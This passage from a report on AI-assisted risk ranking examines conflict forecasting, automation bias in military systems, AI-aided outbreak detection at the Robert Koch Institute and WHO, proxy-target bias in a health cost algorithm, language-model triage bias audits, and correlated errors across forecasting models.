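The main obstacle was a shortage of data. Weather forecasters have records of many ordinary storms, which help them predict cyclones. Wars and coups are rare, their causes vary, and in some regions nobody collects the relevant facts. Most conflict datasets had only a few dozen entries, whereas the researchers wanted tens of thousands. Individual decisions were another obstacle, since no model was likely to be tracking the Tunisian fruit seller whose self-immolation set off the Arab Spring.

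Some companies already sold country risk scores, often as coloured maps. Balakrishnan and colleagues noted that few policymakers need a model to know that Denmark is more stable than Niger. They saw more promise in using AI to track warning signs and work out what might follow once a crisis had begun, especially in places that analysts seldom study.

Models have become far stronger since then. They can probably fill some of the gaps by extracting facts from local news and old archives, but they can't increase the number of coups available for testing a forecast. If ten coups happen and a system gave warning of seven, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. A water company has even fewer past cases for checking a model's score for a dam failure.

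Military use of AI for choosing targets has moved faster. Kahn and colleagues describe how US commanders in the 2026 war against Iran reportedly used the Maven Smart System, which combines data and helps identify targets, to get information in minutes that once took hours or days.

One strike in the Iran war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part Claude had played, if any, and that he said a human makes the final decision. The Pentagon had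 not released its findings by 26 November, so the strike is not yet good evidence for or against automation bias.

Over-reliance can also come from an organization's rules rather than its operators. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) found that the US Army's procedures for its Patriot missiles favoured the automated system, while the Navy's for its AEGIS combat system favoured the human crew. Both approaches have contributed to deaths. In 2003, errors by Patriot's automation contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting AEGIS's correct identification of it as civilian.

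### From one recommendation to a ranked list

The cadets in the aircraft task had their own answer to compare with a single piece of advice, whereas someone who opens a ranked register usually has no ranking of their own. Ranking the water company's 12 risks involves comparing 66 pairs, and a reviewer can accept all 66 judgements just by reading down the page. The experiment may therefore underestimate how often reviewers would let a model's mistake stand. Asking reviewers to score a few risks before they see the model's scores would make their task more like the cadets' task.

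The experiment also could not measure omission errors, where people overlook something that a system has not flagged, because participants had no chance to change their answer when there was no advice. For a register, these errors may be more important. People are also less likely to be blamed for them, since most of us judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action. The problem is worse if an earlier filter, like the FBI's tip score, has already removed the warning.

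The fact-checking results suggest letting a model settle the scores it is confident about, so that staff can concentrate on the doubtful ones. That could save a lot of time, but it worked in the experiment partly because the researchers had nearly 42,000 statements with known answers and could make the AI's confidence match its accuracy. Few organizations have comparable data on their risks. The experiment also counted every mistake equally, whereas wrongly dismissing a dam failure is much worse than wrongly dismissing a late bill. Staff should still review every risk with the highest possible impact, however confident the model is that the risk is unlikely.

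If staff have to write a justification to change a model's score but not to accept it, a tired reviewer will accept it. Asking for one sentence of reasoning in both cases would remove that incentive but add paperwork.

An industry association could test this by giving risk staff from its member companies an invented register that a model had supposedly ranked. Some copies would give contamination too low a score, others would omit it, and the rest would be sound. Researchers would count how many people corrected the score, how many noticed the missing risk, and how many made the sound list worse. They could tell half of the participants that a colleague had done the ranking, to see whether people treat a model's mistakes differently from a person's.

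## Outbreak detection at the Robert Koch Institute and the WHO

Disease outbreaks are better for testing a warning system than wars and coups, which are too rare for a proper test. Outbreaks happen every week, and public health teams record what they find and when. Staff at the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's national public health institute, have used such records to measure what they gain and lose by reading only a small part of the news. They find most of that news with software from the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency. The WHO recently added AI to the software.

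### From a news story to a verified outbreak

Health authorities have long relied on case counts from doctors and laboratories. These counts are fairly reliable, but they arrive late and cover only a few diseases. Event-based surveillance adds unofficial reports, such as a local newspaper's story about sudden deaths in a village. *Evaluating event-based surveillance capacity in Africa* divides the process into five steps: detection, triage, verification, risk assessment and alert.

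*Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* (Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Robert Koch Institute detects outbreaks. Each weekday morning, the officer on duty looks through new articles for signals, or reports of a possible threat. A signal qualifies if the event could harm public health, is unusual, could spread between countries, could lead to limits on travel or trade, or is getting a lot of attention in the German media. The officer checks official sources to confirm the event is real, then considers how likely it is to affect Germany and how badly. At a daily meeting, the team decides which signals to report to the health ministry.

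An outbreak therefore gets much the same two ratings as an entry in a risk register. Press attention alone is enough to qualify a signal for the list, so newspaper editors have some influence over what is on it.

People further up the reporting chain see far fewer signals. Between February and August 2023 the team reported 223 signals, and 27 of them came up in the weekly conference call with state health authorities. The call covered 23% of the signals from the WHO's European Region and 8% of the rest. This focus on Europe is reasonable for officials responsible for health in Germany.

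The WHO has far more to sort. Slides from the WHO (2025) give these monthly figures:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Pieces of information retrieved | 9 million |
| Signals scanned | 60,000 |
| Relevant signals identified | about 1,000 |
| Events highlighted | 40 |
| New events verified | 35 |

Spending ten seconds on each of the 9 million items would take about 150 people a full working month, so software must do most of the initial filtering. This step removes more than 99% of the material.

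### EIOS and its new version

The WHO's software, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), dates from 2017. *Epidemic intelligence data of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, European Region, 2012 to 2022* describes how it worked before the latest upgrade. EIOS monitored about 15,000 public sources, sorted articles into more than 600 categories, such as diseases and public health measures, and identified the places they mentioned. Users save their own filters as "boards", which might show only articles from trusted sources or only those about cholera in East Africa. Users don't see the articles their board filters out, so choosing the filters amounts to setting a cut-off.

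The WHO launched version 2.0 of EIOS on 13 October 2025. By then, more than 110 member states and around 30 organizations were using the system, according to *Public health round-up*. WHO's *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources* reports 120 countries by the end of the year. On the same page, Paolo Tizzani of the World Organisation for Animal Health credits EIOS with roughly 10 to 15% of all official reports of exceptional animal health events. That is a large share, but the figure comes from a satisfied user's testimonial.

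Slides by Morgan (2025), from the WHO's pandemic hub in Berlin, show AI software that transcribes online and FM radio broadcasts and sends the text to EIOS. They list South Sudan and Tanzania as places to implement it, along with speech-recognition models adapted for African languages. They also list semantic search, which finds articles by meaning rather than exact words, and anomaly detection, which looks for unusual changes.

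The WHO's African office has built a separate AI classifier that runs in the user's web browser. According to the September newsletter of EIOS (2025), it distinguishes possible alerts from irrelevant articles and highlights the alerts on the EIOS page. Analysts can still read the other articles, but in a busy week they will probably start with the highlighted ones and may not read many of the others.

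### One more signal from 34,000 more articles

The Robert Koch Institute's board contained 56 sources, which the team had read by hand before it switched to EIOS. To find out what this list missed, an evaluator spent two working weeks in July 2023 screening a second board with more than 1,000 sources, while the officer on duty worked as usual. The team reported 20 signals in that time.

| | Usual board | Wider board |
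|---|---|---|
| Sources | 56 | more than 1,000 |
| Articles to screen | 1,138 | 35,546 |
| Signals captured on the day | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Articles per signal | 76 | 2,222 |

The other four signals came from official channels that are closed to the public, such as the EU's early warning system, and the team has to read those anyway.

At ten seconds per article, reading the usual board for two weeks takes about three hours, and reading the wider board takes about 99 hours, which is more than one person works in that time. With the wider board, the officers would have found one more signal and seen signals a median of half a day earlier. They might gain more time by speeding up their own work, since a median of two days passed between the first article about a signal and the team's report.

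These figures are good evidence for triage, though not necessarily for this particular short list. The evaluation counts every signal equally, but if the one missed signal were the start of a pandemic, catching it would justify 96 hours of extra reading. With only 20 signals, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 53% to 88% for the usual board and from 58% to 92% for the wider one.

The table may also overstate how well both boards performed. Like the FBI's record of serious posts, it leaves out anything that nobody noticed, and Martín-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that the true sensitivity was probably lower. They also counted a signal as captured if any article on the board mentioned it, whether or not an officer noticed. Someone reading 3,500 articles a day would surely overlook a few, so the wider board's small advantage is even less certain.

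### Sources that stopped sending articles

A short list can also shrink without anyone realizing. When the evaluator checked the 56 sources in December 2023, only 35 were active. EIOS marked five of the others as inactive. It did not mark the remaining 16, which had supplied nothing for months, and the team had no routine way to notice that they had stopped.

An officer reading the morning's articles would not have noticed that these sources had stopped working, because a broken feed looks the same as a place with no outbreaks. Some may already have been broken in July, so 56 working sources might have captured more than 15 signals. A hospital could make the same mistake with incident reports if a ward appeared to be the safest only because its reporting form had stopped working.

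The evaluator also identified seven sources on the wider board worth adding to the short list. Adding seven would take much less work than adding a thousand. With almost no effort, staff could also count the articles from each source every month and check the feed if a count suddenly dropped to zero.

### Evaluations since 2023

All of this happened on the old version of EIOS. No evaluation of version 2.0 seems to have appeared yet, so nobody outside the WHO can say whether its AI functions find more outbreaks or only save time.

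*Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also uses data from 2023. It reports that South Korea's disease control agency found 425 events in 99,945 articles over five months, including eight that it found an average of 20 days before they appeared on the WHO's official lists. This is encouraging, but those eight are only about 2% of the events, and the WHO may have known about some of them before listing them.

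For Africa, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues cite an evaluation of how well EIOS detects health events early. Etien Luc Koua, who manages health emergency intelligence for the WHO in the region, spoke about the work in ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026). Of the region's 47 countries, 44 now use EIOS, and the article says that epidemic intelligence has cut the time to detect an outbreak from seven days to two. But epidemic intelligence there also includes routine case reports and alerts sent by mobile phone, so nobody can attribute all of the gain to EIOS, let alone to AI.

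### A language model reads about bird flu

A language model could in principle read the 35,546 articles and pass the best few hundred to the officer. The closest test of this is *Media-Derived Epidemic Intelligence for Avian Influenza*, by Paudyal, Deschinkel and colleagues, who collected 85,381 news items about bird flu in 28 European countries from 2021 to 2026. Qwen 2.5 14B, a small model from 2024, discarded about half as irrelevant. It extracted the place, date, species and type of event from each remaining item and gave the item an urgency score from 1 to 10.

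One expert then annotated 400 of the articles by hand, and the researchers compared the model's answers with the expert's. They used three measures. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are right. Recall, another name for sensitivity, is the share of the right answers that the model found. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A model with perfect precision that finds only a tenth of the right answers gets an F1 of 0.18.

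| What the model had to identify | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the event | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Country | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Whether the article was relevant | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Type of event | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Species | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Town and region | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

The model's average F1 was 0.75, but it rejected one in ten relevant articles and failed to find the location about half the time. A vet needs a more specific location than "France" to visit an outbreak.

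If a model with the same 90% recall had filtered the Robert Koch Institute's wider board, and each of the 16 signals had appeared in only one article, the officers could have expected to see about 14 of them, slightly fewer than on their usual board. If each had appeared in two articles, and the model's mistakes were unrelated, they would have seen nearly all 16. But people widen a search to find stories that few outlets cover, and a filter has the fewest chances to catch those. A stronger model would probably have better recall, but someone would have to measure it specifically on such stories.

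The system's design also limits what it can report. The researchers allowed three types of event: sick or dead wild birds, outbreaks on farms, and changes in policy. They excluded human cases as outside the project's scope, which is fair for a study of animal disease. But if a health agency adopted the system unchanged, an article about an infected farm worker would fit no category, even though such agencies worry most about human infections.

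False alarms also get through. In the paper's example output, the model turns a French article about an animal charity facing higher feed prices into a warning about wild birds with an urgency of 3.

Paudyal and colleagues also report that event dates taken from the news were 13 to 14 days earlier than official notifications. These dates seem to be when the birds fell ill. If a newspaper ran the story a week later, the system could not have raised the alarm before then, so the practical head start may be much shorter than two weeks.

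*EpiGator* (Wu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses models for more of the work. They pick out relevant articles, extract the details that software needs to group articles about the same outbreak, and summarize each group. Grouping can hide a danger, just as merging entries in a risk register can. For example, an article about three unexplained deaths in a district with a malaria outbreak could easily end up in the malaria group, even if the deaths had another cause.

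### Would a model recognize a new disease?

Bird flu has a name, a test and thousands of articles about it, but the outbreaks that health agencies most want to catch early may have none of these.

In *Preparing for Pandemics with Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Rao and colleagues (2026) took early case reports of COVID-19, mpox and Zika, removed the terms that gave away the diagnosis, and asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether each patient might have a disease of pandemic potential. Claude had the highest sensitivity overall. GPT-5 was inconsistent and did poorly on mpox. The sample was small, and newer versions of all three models are now available.

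Models can still use what they know about a disease when its name is removed. These models learned from a huge amount of text written after the COVID-19 pandemic began, so they can readily link pneumonia and loss of smell to COVID-19. A doctor reading the same description in January 2020 would not have known to make that link, and neither would a model trained only on earlier text. The test therefore partly measures whether models can recognize a well-known disease from its description. Nguyen and colleagues list the use of known diseases among their study's limitations.

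Besides sensitivity, an agency needs to know a model's false-positive rate. A model that answered "yes" to every case would have a sensitivity of 100% but would be useless for triage.

For a fairer test, researchers could use a model whose training text ends before a disease appeared. They would mix the first reports of that disease with several hundred reports of ordinary pneumonia, fever and food poisoning, ask the model to rank them all, and count how many ordinary reports it placed above those of the new disease. Models might do quite well if asked which reports no known disease explains, since they wouldn't need to have seen the new disease before. Filters that rely on disease names have more trouble with an unnamed disease, although they may still catch it through its symptoms.

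An older system, Google Flu Trends, performed badly when the pattern changed. As Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge (2022) recount in *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection*, Google researchers built it to estimate flu levels from people's web searches. Its estimates matched official figures well at first, but it failed to detect the 2009 H1N1 pandemic and then overestimated the 2012–13 flu season. Google eventually shut it down.

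### Places that send few signals

Even a filter that classifies every article correctly can rank an outbreak too low if few people wrote about it. Suppose the same disease infects 50 people in each of two districts, and a filter keeps 90% of relevant articles from both.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| People infected | 50 | 50 |
| Articles published | 40 | 2 |
| Articles the filter keeps, on average | 36 | 1.8 |

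The filter treats the two districts equally, and if its mistakes are unrelated to each other, there is a 99% chance that at least one article about District B gets through. But if the software ranks outbreaks by the number of articles, or sends an alert only after five articles, District B will be near the bottom of the list or missing from it, and a more accurate filter would hardly help.

Ganser and colleagues measured how much this kind of counting varies. They studied seasonal flu in 24 countries between 2013 and 2019, comparing the dates of sudden rises in the number of articles in EIOS and HealthMap, a similar system, with laboratory-confirmed cases. The two systems detected 175 of 238 outbreaks, but only 22 (9% of the total) within two weeks of the start. HealthMap detected every outbreak in the United States and 55% of those in India. EIOS detected no outbreak on time in 19 of the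 24 countries.

HealthMap tended to do better in countries with more articles and higher levels of development, and EIOS in countries further from the equator. These and other national characteristics explained between 14% and 59% of the variation in performance, depending on the measure. Language had less effect than the researchers expected. HealthMap collected few reports from 12 countries whose official languages its filters did not cover. The researchers found no clear effect of filter language on performance, but they could easily have missed one with only 24 countries.

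The study probably understates how well both systems perform. Seasonal flu attracts less news coverage than a disease like Ebola, for which a single suspected case can make headlines. EIOS was also new, with only two years of data. Analysts who use it also read the articles rather than just count them.

A model's urgency scores can depend on local news too. In the bird flu study, adding the scores improved predictions of outbreaks in Germany by about four percentage points but brought no consistent improvement in France. Paudyal and colleagues attribute this to differences between the two countries' media. If results can differ this much between two neighbouring countries with plenty of newspapers, a score that works in Germany may be of little use in a country with less news coverage, such as Burundi.

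Official reporting is also uneven. *Factors influencing the timeliness of reporting highly pathogenic avian influenza outbreaks* finds that some European countries might report bird flu outbreaks up to eight times faster than others. An agency that relied on government reports instead of news would still learn of outbreaks in some places much later than in others.

Radio transcription is a sensible response, because many places with few news websites have a local station. Ganser and colleagues suggest another: when an alert rests on very few reports, the software should warn users that the information is probably unreliable. It should also warn them when a site sends few or no reports. A depot that reports no near misses in a year may be well run, or its staff may have stopped filling in the form. A risk team could compare each site's reports with the number expected for its size, and telephone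 the sites that send too few.

### Four warnings before the 2026 Ebola outbreak

Detecting a signal is useful only if someone follows it up. On 5 May 2026 the WHO learned of an unknown illness with high mortality in Ituri, an eastern province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026) records that four health workers had died within four days. Ten days later, a laboratory in Kinshasa identified Bundibugyo virus, one of the viruses that cause Ebola disease. By then there were 246 suspected cases and 65 suspected deaths, about five times as many as when the West African outbreak became public in 2014, according to Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026). By 12 November, WHO's *Alert and response* (2026) listed 11,228 confirmed cases and 5,475 deaths.

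The Bundibugyo virus had been spreading for weeks before anyone identified it. In *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026), Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann reviewed what BEACON, their outbreak-monitoring programme at Boston University, had reported from the region that spring.

| Date | Place | What BEACON reported | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | North Kivu, DR Congo | A suspected Ebola case | Never made public |
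| 10 March | Kasaï, DR Congo | One death, and others with similar symptoms | Reportedly negative for Ebola |
| 30 March | Burundi, near the Congolese border | 35 people ill, five of whom died | Negative for more than 200 pathogens |
| 22 April | South Sudan | Three suspected cases of haemorrhagic fever | Negative for Ebola and three other diseases |

Bhadelia and colleagues do not claim that any of these cases belonged to the outbreak. Kasaï is far from Ituri, and more common diseases can look like Ebola. But health authorities had not publicly explained any of the four cases when the researchers wrote their paper.

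The problem was in the testing. The first samples from Ituri also came back negative, because the provincial laboratory's standard Ebola test doesn't detect Bundibugyo virus. A better news filter would not have helped, since people had already found the reports and sent teams to investigate.

A language model with access to the test's documentation might have added a note that a negative result did not rule out Bundibugyo. It might also have flagged that four similar reports had arrived in seven weeks. But a model that scored each report separately could reasonably have lowered this report's score because of the "negative for Ebola" result, moving it down the list when someone needed to order a different test.

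Risk teams can guard against this by recording "tested negative" and "explained" as separate outcomes. If the water company's customers complain of a strange taste and a test for one chemical is negative, the complaint should stay open at its original score until someone finds the cause.

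## A health programme that ranked patients by expected cost

Like the laboratory test in Ituri, a risk score can miss a danger because it measures the wrong thing. The best-known example of such a proxy target is an American health care algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their future costs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that the algorithm predicted costs accurately but gave Black patients the same scores as white patients who were less ill. The algorithm was much simpler than a language model, but a risk register can contain the same mistake.

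### How the programme chose patients

Patients in the programme got help from dedicated nurses and extra appointments with their doctors. This was expensive, so health systems wanted to offer it to the people who needed it most. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict their total medical costs in the following year. It did not use race. The hospital in the study treated the prediction as a measure of need. Patients in the top 3% of predicted costs qualified automatically, and doctors considered whether to enrol the rest of the top 45%.

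The researchers compared the health of patients with equal scores, using scores and medical records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score.

Black patients made up 12% of the records and 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, but their share of those who qualified should have been higher still because they were sicker on average. Comparing the two percentages without accounting for health would not have revealed the problem, and might have made the algorithm seem to favour Black patients.

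To estimate how much higher the Black share would be, the researchers simulated replacing white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share rose to 46.5%. No real algorithm could be expected to reach this often-quoted figure, because the simulation used illnesses that patients turned out to have later and made swaps in only one direction.

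### Why an accurate prediction gave a biased ranking

Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, averaging $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients at the median score. The bias came from treating cost as a measure of need, because care for Black patients cost on average $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

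Everyone in the study had insurance, but some patients may have had trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to discrimination and to Black patients' lower trust in the health system. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

Suppose two patients have the same four illnesses. The first sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year. The second lives two bus rides from the clinic, misses appointments and costs $10,200. An algorithm trained on their records correctly predicts that each will cost about as much next year as this year. If the cut-off is $11,000, the first patient gets a nurse and the second doesn't, although they are equally ill and the second may have more to gain. Leaving race out of the algorithm's data makes no difference, because the past bills already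 reflect the missed care.

### Changing the target

The researchers then trained three new algorithms in the same way, each to predict something different. The table describes the 3% of patients that each one ranked highest.

| What the algorithm predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
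| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-ranked patients and found more illness overall, but it was worse at finding expensive patients. That may matter to an insurer. The researchers trained their own cost algorithm on this hospital's patients, which may be why its Black share was 14.1% and the original algorithm's was 17.7%.

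*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy, 2019) found the same kind of bias in models trained on spending data from a national survey. An organization that has only a proxy target may do better by giving the algorithm less information. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) reanalysed data released with the original study and found that leaving out some inputs could make the ranking more accurate and fairer. One likely reason is that inputs such as past spending help predict who gets care as well as who needs it.

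Recorded illness is also a proxy. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) points out that a diagnosis of diabetes depends partly on how often someone sees a doctor. Black patients in the 2019 study had fewer outpatient visits than white patients. Their records may therefore have left out more of their illnesses, in which case the study understates the gap.

### Would doctors have chosen better?

The study compares the patients who enrolled, 1.3% of the sample, with groups of the same size chosen entirely by algorithm. It can't show whom doctors would have chosen without a score.

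| How the patients were chosen | Black patients | Share of all chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment, using scores and doctors' judgement | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions | 29.2% | 7.6% |

It is doubtful that the doctors corrected any of the bias, although Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that they corrected a small part of it. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have produced a group that was 18.3% Black. The paper reports p = 0.83 for the difference from actual enrolment, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

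Despite the bias, choosing patients strictly by predicted cost would have enrolled sicker patients than the hospital's actual process did. Eligibility rules and other administrative factors also affected enrolment, so doctors' judgement may not explain the whole gap. Still, relying on doctors instead of the algorithm would not necessarily have helped the sickest patients, and choosing patients by predicted illness looks much better than either approach.

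### The company and the regulators

The company behind the algorithm repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the company tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the paper appeared, the researchers still only hoped to include such improvements in a future version of the algorithm.

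Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* identifies the company as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. UnitedHealth welcomed the finding, which no one disputed, that its model was "highly predictive of cost". It said hospitals should also use other information, above all doctors' knowledge of their patients. New York's regulators told the company to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study. Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, noted that the study covered only one medical centre and said that abandoning such tools would be "throwing the baby out with the bathwater".

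In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) banned discrimination through "patient care decision support tools", which include paper flowcharts as well as software. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* (2024) explains that hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or certain other traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The duty to identify tools would probably have covered the 2019 algorithm, but only because it used age and sex. A cost model without such inputs could be just as biased, and that duty would not cover it, though the general ban would.

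Hospitals had to comply by May 2025. According to the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*, a reorganization at HHS and the removal of online guidance had by then made it less clear whether the department would enforce the rule. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a later rule that stops HHS from using disparate impact to determine discrimination under Title VI, the civil rights law for federally funded programmes. Disparate impact is harm to one group from a policy that is neutral on paper, which is the kind of bias the cost algorithm had. It is unclear how much the change will weaken the 2024 rule, which rests on a different law.

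### Language models in emergency triage

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models give equally ill patients different priority. Ten open models rated how urgently children in an emergency department needed care, on a scale of 1 to 5. They then rated the same cases again with one detail added, such as the family's race, insurance or housing. The prompt included an instruction to ignore such details.

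One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its rating in 16.0% of comparisons. A version the team had trained further on triage cases changed its rating in 5.3%. Larger models and models built for medicine were not consistently steadier. All ten models are weaker than today's leading models, but Aljohani and colleagues also cite a study by Omar and colleagues of nine models and 1,000 emergency cases, which found differences by race, housing and income that had no medical justification.

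The 2019 algorithm would have passed this kind of test for race, because race was not among its inputs. The test only detects whether a model reacts to a label, so it misses bias in the target the model is trained to predict. The steadiest model in the audit was trained partly on urgency levels assigned by nurses, and several studies have found that those levels differ by race, language and insurance. A model could therefore ignore the added details and still reproduce the nurses' bias.

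*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) checked for both kinds of problem by changing the patient's gender in more than 9,000 emergency cases, running both versions through models from five companies, and comparing the ratings with later hospital admissions. Ratings could be well calibrated against admissions within groups of patients and still shift consistently in one direction when the gender changed. As with the cost algorithm, matching one recorded outcome well did not rule out bias.

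### Do models favour risks that people often write about?

The cost algorithm at least had a clear target, whereas a manager who asks a chatbot for "the most important risks" hasn't given it one. The model may give priority to dangers that are common in its training text, recently in the news or easy to describe. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but there is evidence for parts of the argument.

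News coverage is a poor guide to how common outbreaks and other dangers are. *Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers* (2020) cites a study of two newspapers from 1975 that found they gave too much space to violent and catastrophic deaths and too little to every form of disease. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) links a model's judgements of how popular something is to how often it appears in the training text.

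The closest evidence on ranking comes from Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*. They asked ten models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for the length of each. The models often gave an answer that contradicted their own figures. Models were 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the larger item was also the more famous one. A model that got 60% right when the less famous item was larger would get 66% to 75% right when the more famous one was.

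The order of the two items usually affected the answer more than their fame did. One very small model was nearly twice as likely to answer correctly when the larger item was in the position it tended to choose. Bigger models made better use of the figures, and asking models to reason step by step helped at every size. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, so today's leading models may do better.

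Some evidence points the other way. In the test on steel news, GPT-4o missed far more geopolitical risks than financial ones, although geopolitics is not an obscure subject. *OptimismBench* (2026) found that subject area explained only 1.4% of the variation in how far models' forecasts leaned towards optimism or pessimism. But its subject areas are broad, such as "policy", so it can't show whether models overrate particular famous dangers.

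It is therefore a reasonable guess that a model would rank ransomware too far above a corroded valve. Researchers could test this by writing pairs of register entries with the same likelihood, cost and number of people at risk, one about a famous danger and one about an obscure one, and varying the order of the entries. If models put the famous danger first much more than half the time, the guess would be right. People should take the same test, since they tend to overestimate dangers that come easily to mind.

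### Stating the target

Even a model with no such preference can't give a useful ranking until someone decides what "important" means. Here are four of the water company's risks, with invented figures.

| Risk | Chance in a year | Cost if it happens | People seriously hurt | Rank by expected cost | Rank by expected injuries | Rank by worst case for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware attack | 20% | £5 million | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
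| Late customer bills | 90% | £1 million | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Contamination | 5% | £4 million | 40 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Dam failure | 0.01% | £500 million | 300 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Each ranking is correct for its own target. A board that cares about both money and safety could ask for two lists, or choose a weight for each concern and record the weights. Whoever writes the prompt should also ask the model to estimate the likelihood and harm of each risk before ranking anything, and to repeat the ranking with the entries in a different order.

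A stated target can still be the wrong one. If the company ranks districts by expected repair costs, a district where it has put off repairs for years will look cheap, and its leaking mains will again get low priority. Staff should compare the ranking with something closer to what they care about, such as leaks found by inspectors who visit every district equally often. This check can use a small sample. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a tool for comparing possible targets, which the researchers tried on 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data available to them.

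### Checking the ranking of rare risks

Obermeyer and colleagues had about 100,000 patient-years of records, and chronic illness is common. A water company has far fewer disasters to learn from. Suppose a model puts the chance of a major chlorine leak at 1% a year when it is really 3%. The chance of ten years without a leak would be 90% at the model's rate and 74% at the true rate, so the company would learn very little from a decade without one. If 200 similar companies pooled their records for ten years, they could expect about 60 leaks instead of the 20 the model predicted, and the error would be obvious.

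Pooling wouldn't be enough for dam failures. Those 200 companies would probably see no failures in ten years, whether the chance was 1 in 10,000 a year or three times that. A high ranking may also prompt repairs that make the ranking look exaggerated, an example of what *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) calls "intervention effects".

Engineers can instead check how well the model predicts the faults that lead to failures, such as blocked spillways or increasing seepage, which happen often enough to count. But recorded faults are also a proxy target, and a dam that inspectors rarely visit will have few on record. The company should therefore record how often inspectors visit each dam as well as what they find.

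## When organizations rely on the same models

Two hundred water companies could pool their records to find mistakes that none of them would find alone. But if they all use the same language model to rank their risks, they may all overlook the same danger, in which case no company could learn of it from another's register. This reliance on one model, or on models that behave alike, is called monoculture. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy every field of the same crop.

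Buying models from different developers would protect the 200 companies only if those models made different mistakes. Researchers have tried to measure whether they do, but this is difficult.

### Three models and 568 forecasts

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each question asked whether some event would happen, and each had resolved as yes or no between 2019 and 2025. The models read the question and some background, then gave a probability. Counting yes as 1 and no as 0, Spiro defined

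error = forecast − outcome

A forecast of 70% has an error of 0.7 if the event doesn't happen and −0.3 if it does. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, an average of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models work as "a single oracle with noise", so a person who consults all three learns little more than from one.

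The table gives their Brier scores, on which lower is better and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

| Forecaster | All 568 questions | Without 154 suspect questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.183 | 0.242 |
| Gemini | 0.182 | 0.248 |
| Claude | 0.161 | 0.212 |
| Metaculus crowd | 0.084 | 0.100 |

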